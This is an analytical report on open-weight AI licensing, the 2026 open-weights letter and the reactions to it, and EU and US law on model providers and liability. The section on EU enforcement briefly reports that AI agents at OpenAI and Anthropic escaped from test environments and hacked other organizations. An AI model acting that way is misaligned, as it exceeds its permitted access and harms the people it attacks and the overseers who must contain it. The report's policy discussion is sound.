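| Zhipu | Research only (2023), then MIT (2025 and 2026) | Cloud income rose from 15% to about a quarter of revenue in 2025 | Looser |
| Mistral | Apache (2023), research licence (2024), then Apache for Large 3 but a revenue ceiling for Devstral 2 (2025) | Annualized revenue rose from $20 million to over $400 million in the year to February 2026 | Mixed |

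Only Moonshot clearly fits the pattern of developers tightening their terms as their revenue grows. Its models also improved greatly over the same year, so it could have tightened its terms because K3 was worth more than K2, regardless of its revenue. Zhipu loosened its terms while its access revenue was growing, and Mistral published its largest model under the Apache license during its fastest growth. Alderson's claim of a general tightening fits the first half of 2026 better than the longer record. RedMonk, which tracks 96 models and counts 51% as open in some way, sees no clear trend toward or away from openness.

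Another possible explanation is that developers tighten their terms when other companies start making money from their models, rather than when their own income reaches some level. That would explain why the new clauses mostly apply to hosts rather than ordinary business users. It would also fit the timing, since Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta all introduced limits on hosts between July and October 2026, just as Vercel's customers began spending large sums on open-weight models.

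Competition, however, pushes developers to release their weights and charge less for them. A developer that charges too much for its weights, or withholds them, risks losing users to a free model that is nearly as good. Alibaba released the weights of its Max line right after Moonshot published K3, much as OpenAI published gpt-oss after DeepSeek published R1.

DeepSeek's licensing is hard to explain in terms of money, because it chose a licence that lets other companies sell access to its models without paying, and dozens do. Now that it has outside investors, its next few licences will be a good test. If it starts requiring large hosts to pay, that would suggest its earlier free licensing depended on how it was funded. If it keeps using the MIT licence while its investors wait for a return, Liang's explanation will look much stronger.

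## Who defended open weights in 2026, and who did not

If how a company makes money affects whether it releases its own weights, it should also affect what the company asks governments to do about open weights. In July 2026, nearly every large American technology company took a public position on open-weights policy within about a week, so their positions can be compared.

The dispute began with Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July, planning to publish its weights on the 27th, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered the milder restrictions of putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American hosts of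 Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who wanted little regulation stopped those plans, but some of those colleagues had since left.

This time the options included sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. That ban would have ended Moonshot's hopes of sharing in those companies' hosting revenue.

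### The letter and its first signatories

On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations published an open letter to American policymakers. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), never mentions China. The signatories argue that American leadership in AI depends less on having the best model than on getting useful models into factories, hospitals and small businesses. Open weights let a start-up build on an advanced model without training one. They also let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and create competition among cloud providers and chipmakers as well as developers.

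The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The only attacks they discuss are cyberattacks, and they don't mention biological weapons.

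They ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a common technique, but accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern.

The table sorts the 25 by how they mainly earn or receive money.

| Main source of money | First signatories |
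|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell |
| Cloud services and business software | Microsoft, IBM |
| Software and services that use AI models | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Advertising | Meta |
| Models, with at least some weights published or promised | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection |
| Sharing or comparing other people's models | Hugging Face, Arena |
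| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Mining | Mariana Minerals |
| Non-profits and associations | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

Almost none of the companies that signed the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model. James (2026) writes in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none did, but Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its cloud, and Meta began charging for its closed Muse Spark 1.1 that same month. Neither company depends on this income. Most of the other signatories buy AI or sell something that goes with it, so cheaper models would help them.

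### The closed sellers join

OpenAI signed the open-weights letter within hours, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists the company among 32 signatories on 24 July. Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amazon signed on Monday 27 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

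The final list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names by 3 August. It includes SpaceX, but not its subsidiary xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic is not on the list, but neither are Apple and Oracle, so a company's absence doesn't prove that it disagreed.

OpenAI's signature was a surprise because its staff had been warning about Chinese open models all month. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and predicted that the government would create regulatory risk around the Chinese ones, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. The day before OpenAI signed, Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an unnamed OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

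OpenAI's official position was milder. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that having more models was good.

Signing the letter didn't require OpenAI to publish anything. It suggests that customers use small specialized models for most tasks and keep "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", which would still leave a market for companies that sell frontier models.

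Amazon had a more direct reason to sign, because its Bedrock service sells access to open-weight models. Bedrock added 18 of them in December 2025, including China's MiniMax M2, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). Amazon signed despite its stake in Anthropic, whose Claude models Bedrock also sells. Garman, its cloud chief, wrote that parts of the letter needed further definition but that Amazon supported its general direction.

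### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei described two dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are public, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army.

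His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. Open weights may make this worse, since they are hard to monitor and impossible to recall. But he thinks forbidding American businesses to use such models would do nothing about it, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and wrote that this had never been his goal.

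He asked for these measures instead:

- **Chips:** The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling. Amodei argues that China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips.
- **Distillation:** The government should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones despite the chip shortage.
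- **Testing:** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

Amodei agreed with the letter on access, competition, customer control and the legal treatment of distillation. He disagreed that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He wants testing to settle such questions, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio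 that might make open models safer.

The word "necessarily" makes the two sides look further apart than they are. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they were firmer about its value for cyber defence. They had some recent evidence for that value, since Hugging Face had just used an open-weight model to analyse a break-in after closed models refused to help. But that case is little evidence that open weights would help defend against a biological virus.

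### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, had been attacking Anthropic's motives for months. In October 2025 he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). According to Fortune (2026), he meant that Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that only it can easily follow. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

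On 19 July 2026, three days after Kimi K3's launch, Sacks widened the accusation to "the leading closed labs", which he said wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The source didn't name any labs, and an ally's proposal might not have been Anthropic's, so this account doesn't establish that Amodei's denial was false.

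The Information provides better evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. It reported that the two companies were quietly lobbying for government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceX's AI business, and were raising alarms about Chinese open models. Some of those competitors wanted the government to focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were considered the most capable. Each side therefore favoured rules that would burden the other. Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with Amodei's statement, though, because he openly asks for every capable model to be tested.

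All of Amodei's proposals would also help Anthropic's sales. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. The testing rule would be the same for open and closed models but could restrict open models more. If a test finds that a model can help plan a cyberattack, a closed developer can add safeguards and still sell the model. Safeguards are much weaker once the weights are public, so a developer that planned to publish the weights may have to keep the model closed or remove the dangerous capability.

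There is also evidence against the charge. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic can afford such tests more easily than a small company can, but Amodei suggests exempting small companies whose models aren't very capable. Anthropic's proposals would mostly burden Moonshot, Meta and Anthropic itself, rather than the start-ups Sacks says he is defending.

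Sacks has financial interests too. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, say they have sold large parts of their AI investments, but Gizmodo reports that people still question his position. Investors in start-ups benefit when the start-ups pay less for models. The newsletter Newcomer describes more than 200 start-ups and investors organizing a trade association in support of Chinese open-weight developers.

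### What Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta stood to gain

Nvidia led the public campaign. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) argues that the extra chip sales from free models could matter more to Nvidia over time. OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers, but both want to depend less on Nvidia, so Nvidia may increasingly need customers who run open models.

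The letter also leaves out Amodei's first request, to stop selling powerful chips to China, which is the policy that would cost Nvidia the most. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) describes how Nvidia lobbied to keep that market open. A debate about whether to ban free models suits Nvidia better than one about who may buy its chips.

Microsoft "shepherded" the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The company sells access to open models through its cloud and rents out the kind of computing that the letter asks the government to make more available. But it has also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which could lose sales to free models. Microsoft's interests therefore conflict much as Amazon's do.

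Meta signed a letter praising open weights while its own best model was closed, and it didn't publish new weights until August. Opposing restrictions helped keep its rivals' products cheap and let Meta decide later what to release.

Some people on this side admitted that price mattered. Replit, a signatory, builds programming tools on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure", which he thought everyone would welcome. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power.

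### What the government decided

The government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. After the letter, it turned to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times. In August, officials told CNN that the government was not preparing a ban, KEYT reports.

That month the White House also finished a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. It didn't publish the details, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the process leaves out open-weight models. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the process was never the right tool for the Chinese models Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it relies on developers' cooperation. That doesn't explain why it would also leave out American open-weight models.

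The letter's influence on any of this is hard to judge. Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that in June, before Kimi K3 existed, the government was already delaying blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid worsening relations with China. Industry officials also didn't expect harsh measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

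By mid-October the American government had still not blacklisted anyone over distillation, and Zhou describes a narrower approach that includes bans on government purchases of Chinese models. In late November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported American limits on some advanced computing outside China. These limits could delay Zhipu's next model from November into 2027 and give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their customers. So far, the government has moved closer to Amodei's position on chips but further from his position on testing.

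### Did income predict who signed?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. The table applies that idea to the largest companies involved, on the assumption that a company will sign unless most of its income comes from selling access to closed models.

| Company | Main income | Expected to sign? | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
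| Nvidia | Chips | Yes | Yes, in the first 25 |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Yes | Yes, in the first 25 |
| Meta | Advertising | Yes | Yes, in the first 25 |
| Google | Advertising | Yes | Yes, 25–26 July |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud services | Yes | Yes, 27 July |
| SpaceX | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Yes | Yes, by 3 August |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and API fees | No | Yes, 24 July |
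| Anthropic | Usage fees and subscriptions | No | No |

Income correctly predicts seven of the eight, but so does guessing that everyone will sign, so the final list is almost useless for testing whether income matters.

Apart from Meta, no company that sold its own closed model near the frontier was on the first list of signatories. Google, Amazon and SpaceX get most of their income from other products, so they could have been expected to sign at once. Selling a closed model seems to have made even companies that don't depend on it slower to sign. But their lawyers may just have needed the weekend to review the request, and the organizers, who chose whom to approach first, would naturally have started with companies likely to agree.

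OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on revenue from selling access to their models, both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both had warned officials about Chinese open models. OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't, so their source of income can't explain the difference. Signing was less awkward for OpenAI because it had published some weights of its own. Both companies also had reason to fear government control of releases. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and officials had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market that same month, which gave Anthropic at least as much reason for concern as OpenAI.

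OpenAI's case suggests that signing the letter committed a company to little. OpenAI kept its best models closed and went on asking for a national framework. Google also committed to little by signing. Ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test models before release, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In September, Amazon also called for "rigorous testing," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Google and Amazon could sign the letter and still agree with much of Amodei's third request.

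Refusing to sign probably hurt Anthropic more than signing would have. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners just before its share sale. If Anthropic had only wanted to protect its sales, it could have signed as OpenAI did and kept lobbying. Its refusal is some evidence that Amodei believes what he wrote, though Axios notes that Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational.

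### When a convenient belief may still be right

A company can profit from a policy that also benefits the public, so Anthropic's and Nvidia's profits aren't evidence of whether open weights help attackers more than defenders. People who sell no models have taken similar positions. Brookings, a think tank, published a case against banning Chinese open-weight models. It compared a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House, worries that losing Chinese models would harm research.

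A belief can also come before the business that profits from it. Someone who thinks published weights are dangerous is more likely to start a company that keeps them private, and someone who loves open-source software is more likely to work at Hugging Face. Their incomes would then match their opinions even if money had never changed anyone's mind. For example, Sutskever wrote his email about becoming less open years before OpenAI had a product.

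Belief is easiest to tell apart from interest when the two conflict, as they did for Anthropic over Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the security vulnerability that led to the model's removal. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic was then making much the same case as the letter it later declined to sign. This looks bad for a company that wants the government to screen models, but Anthropic may have been right about the vulnerability. It would be stronger evidence of self-interest if Anthropic opposed a mandatory test of the kind Amodei asked for after one of its own models had failed it.

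For Nvidia, a comparable case would be a very good open model that ran best on a competitor's chips. If Huang defended its release as strongly as he defended Kimi K3, it would be hard to attribute his position to chip sales. Similarly, it would be hard to attribute Microsoft's position to its business interests if it opposed limits on a free model that was taking customers from OpenAI.

Private documents would also help, as the emails from *Musk v. Altman* did for OpenAI. A draft law that Anthropic had sent to officials would show where it wanted to set the threshold for testing, and whether that threshold was based on danger or simply covered its competitors.

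Amodei has also said what should decide the matter, which makes his position easier to check than most. If careful tests found that open models as capable as Claude gave attackers little extra help, and Anthropic still wanted tighter rules for open models, the charge of regulatory capture would look much stronger. The letter's signatories, in turn, should say whether they would support withholding an open model that testers found could help someone make a pandemic virus.

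## Who is responsible in law

The EU already regulates developers of AI models directly. California does so more lightly, and New York will start in January 2027. Liability law lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation, and contracts set out what developers and their customers owe one another. Only the EU's rules deal with published weights in any detail.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", which is normally the company that develops the model and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. This applies wherever the company is based, and whether it charges for the model or gives it away. Uploading weights for download and opening an API both count as making a model available.

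The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these terms. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ computing operations and the model can produce text, speech, images or video. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*.

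Each provider has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

A developer has extra duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest these duties by arguing that its model is less capable than the amount of computing suggests, but not by citing its safeguards.

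A strong model can fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each token and each weight in use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each one:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold, although V3 was among the best open-weight models when DeepSeek published it in December 2024. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

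### When a free model is exempt

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about that data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and explain the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, so a licence that allows only research doesn't qualify. The licence can require credit, or require others to share changed versions on the same terms. It can also forbid uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't target particular groups.

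The developer must not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A developer loses the exemption if it charges businesses, charges for use above a certain scale, or requires users to buy support to get the model. It also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own site and charges users or shows them advertisements there. Collecting personal data counts as charging unless the developer uses the data only for security.

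Developers can sell optional services without losing the exemption for that reason. For example, DeepSeek can sell API access to a model that anyone can download, and Alibaba could sell a premium version with extra features. The table applies the guidance to some of the licences described earlier. Its entries are interpretations, not rulings by the Commission.

| Model | Main condition | Would the licence qualify? |
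|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Keep the copyright notice | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Large products must display the model's name | Probably, since this is a form of credit |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with revenue above $20 million need an agreement | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Large hosts and makers of work assistants need a licence | No |
| Devstral 2 | No rights for companies with revenue above $20 million a month | No |
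| Mistral Large 2 | Non-commercial use only | No |

The exemption therefore lets a developer charge for access to its model but not collect licence fees. A developer that wants a share of other hosts' income has to give up the exemption.

That probably isn't much of a sacrifice. If hosts sold $100 million of access to Kimi K3 in a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $30 million, surely more than the cost of the documentation and a representative in Europe. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so their developers have no exemption to lose.

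Published weights already give outsiders some of the information that documentation would, but publishing them is no substitute for assessing and reducing risks. The EU therefore imposes the same duties on developers of the most powerful models whether or not they publish the weights.

### Modifiers, hosts and users

The Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes a model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a rough test, a change is significant if it took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

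Above the threshold, a modifier has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also take on the full safety duties for the new version. Cursor would have these duties for Composer 2.5 if Kimi K2.5 posed systemic risk and Cursor's own training used more than a third as much computing as Moonshot's.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the compute originally used to train it. For DeepSeek V3, a third of the original compute would be enough to train on about 5 trillion more tokens. Someone trying to stop the model from refusing requests might use 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. That is 10 million tokens, about 500,000 times fewer. Some methods edit the weights directly and need no further training.

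The guidelines leave some room for a different result, because the one-third compute threshold is only an "indicative criterion". The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, and removing safeguards might count as such a change. The FAQ, however, presents the compute threshold as the deciding test and says that most fine-tuning falls below it.

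The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee what very large modifications will do. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of the model's safeguards. A developer that publishes a model with systemic risk would then have to assess how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, although the guidelines don't state this requirement.

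A site such as Hugging Face is not the provider of a model that somebody else uploads. A company that runs a downloaded model and sells access to it probably isn't the provider either, because the developer has already made the model available in the EU. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider.

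Meta did something similar with Llama 4. Its terms gave companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal models, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them. A developer that excludes Europe completely can avoid the Act, but European users must then take on the developer's duties or choose another model.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's model is the provider of an "AI system", and an organization that uses the system in its work is a "deployer". If the product has a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, its provider will have further duties from 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). These duties will be the same whether the product runs on Qwen or Claude. People who use AI privately have no deployer duties under the Act, but criminal law still applies to how they use it.

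The EU has also banned "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban extends to systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. It is unclear which measures would be reasonable if customers can remove them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed procedures, which took effect on 10 August. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

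The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A developer that has kept its weights private can comply by switching off its API, but one that has published them can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Many of the requests concerned copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Copyright duties also apply to open-source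 developers.

The best-known cases involve closed developers. During the summer, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research.

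Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests asked about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". A developer that publishes weights can't monitor models running on other people's machines, and it isn't clear what the AI Office would accept instead.

### American laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

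"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the large developers. The law gives victims no new right to sue for their losses.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will be similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

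The changes to New York's RAISE Act bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk notes that both laws require large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and to report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing. Fisher Phillips gives the threshold as $500 million, the same as California's. But New York lets its financial regulator write further rules, and developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The Act doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate group, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

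Neither state exempts open weights. In California, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, just as selling access does. However, a large developer's framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft, and this duty ends for a model once the developer publishes its weights.

The revenue threshold treats companies less equally. Most of the startups that publish their best models earned far less than $500 million in 2025, so the heaviest duties fall mainly on the big closed developers and on large companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia. Moonshot may pass the threshold soon, since at August's rate it would take in more than $400 million in the last five months of 2026 alone. It is unclear whether California could collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

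No equivalent federal law existed when Cooley wrote in March 2026. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. President Trump has instead tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 he told federal agencies to challenge overly burdensome state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

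One earlier federal rule did distinguish between published and closed models. In January 2025, the Biden administration required export licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in some countries, but could have published them without one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

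### Suing for compensation

These regulations let governments punish a developer, but people who are harmed usually have to rely on liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including software that customers use online, is a product. Models already on sale, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, stay under the older rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

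A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury or for damage to private property or data. A company that loses money in a cyberattack has to sue on another legal basis.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Non-profit developers such as Ai2 should usually benefit from this exemption. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, a person harmed by the product can sue that company but not the model's developer.

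Moonshot probably can't use this exemption for a future model released on Kimi K3's terms, because the company restricts large hosts and wants a share of their revenue. DeepSeek's position is harder to predict. Under the AI Act, it can sell optional API access and still count as an open-source provider, but a court applying the Directive might decide that the same API business makes the release commercial.

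A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from missing safety updates that were within the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps its weights private can update the model for everyone, so it has little excuse for missing updates. Courts will have to decide how much control a developer has over updates to published weights, since it can't make anyone install them.

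Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control is treated as the manufacturer. A company that removes a model's safeguards and sells the modified version could therefore be liable, even if it used far less training compute than the AI Act's threshold.

Negligence is the other main basis for a claim. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. No court has yet decided whether a company is negligent if someone uses its published weights in a large attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026).

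American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. If $5 million of extra testing would reduce expected harm by $20 million, skipping the tests looks negligent. This comparison is harder to apply to published weights because users can remove many of the usual precautions. The lasting precautions are leaving out the dangerous ability or withholding the weights, but withholding them also denies the model to everyone who would have used it well.

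In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over her son's suicide against Character.AI, whose chatbot is a closed product. The judge also kept Google in the case, partly because the mother alleged that Google had supplied a component and helped build it into the product. That argument would be harder to use against a developer that only publishes weights, because it doesn't help build them into products. The parties settled before trial.

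Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that somebody else was responsible.

### What the contracts promise

The MIT licence provides software "as is", without any warranty, and disclaims liability for damage. DeepSeek released R1 under this licence, so a company that downloads the model and suffers serious harm from one of its answers has almost no contractual claim against DeepSeek. Apache 2.0 has similar terms. Meta's Llama licences went further and required users to cover Meta's costs if their use of the model led to a claim against Meta.

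Sellers of API access give business customers somewhat more protection. OpenAI and Anthropic promise, with various exceptions, to defend them against claims that the service infringes copyright. But the two companies generally limit their other liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty answer could normally recover at most $200,000.

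An API seller can enforce its usage policy by closing an account, while a developer whose open-weight licence forbids certain uses has to find out who broke the terms and go to court. The MIT licence doesn't forbid any particular uses.

A customer that wants an open-weight model and a supplier it can hold liable can buy access from a hosting provider, if the provider accepts liability in its contract. Contract terms don't bind an injured outsider who never agreed to them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

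### One attack, two arrangements

Suppose that in 2027 an extortionist uses an AI agent to break into the network of a private clinic in Lyon and lock its records. The clinic spends €2 million on recovery. It also has to postpone an operation, and the patient suffers a lasting injury. Both versions of the case involve a model that poses systemic risk and came out after the new Directive took effect.

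In one version, the extortionist uses a closed model through its developer's API and disguises each step as an authorized security test. In the other, the developer has published the weights. An anonymous hobbyist has removed the safeguards with a little fine-tuning and uploaded the modified model, and a small hosting company outside the EU sells access to it.

| Who | Closed model through an API | Modified copy on a host's servers |
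|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Guilty of a crime and liable for the damage | The same |
| Developer | Must assess risks and report the incident; victims could argue that its safeguards were defective or its monitoring careless | Must have assessed risks before release; has a good defence because someone else removed the safeguards |
| Modifier | None | Probably below the AI Act's threshold; may be outside the Directive if it earned nothing; hard to find |
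| Host | The developer itself | Probably not the model's provider; victims could sue it for selling an unsafe product or ignoring warning signs |
| Site that stored the weights | None | Not the model's provider; may have to act once it learns of illegal content |

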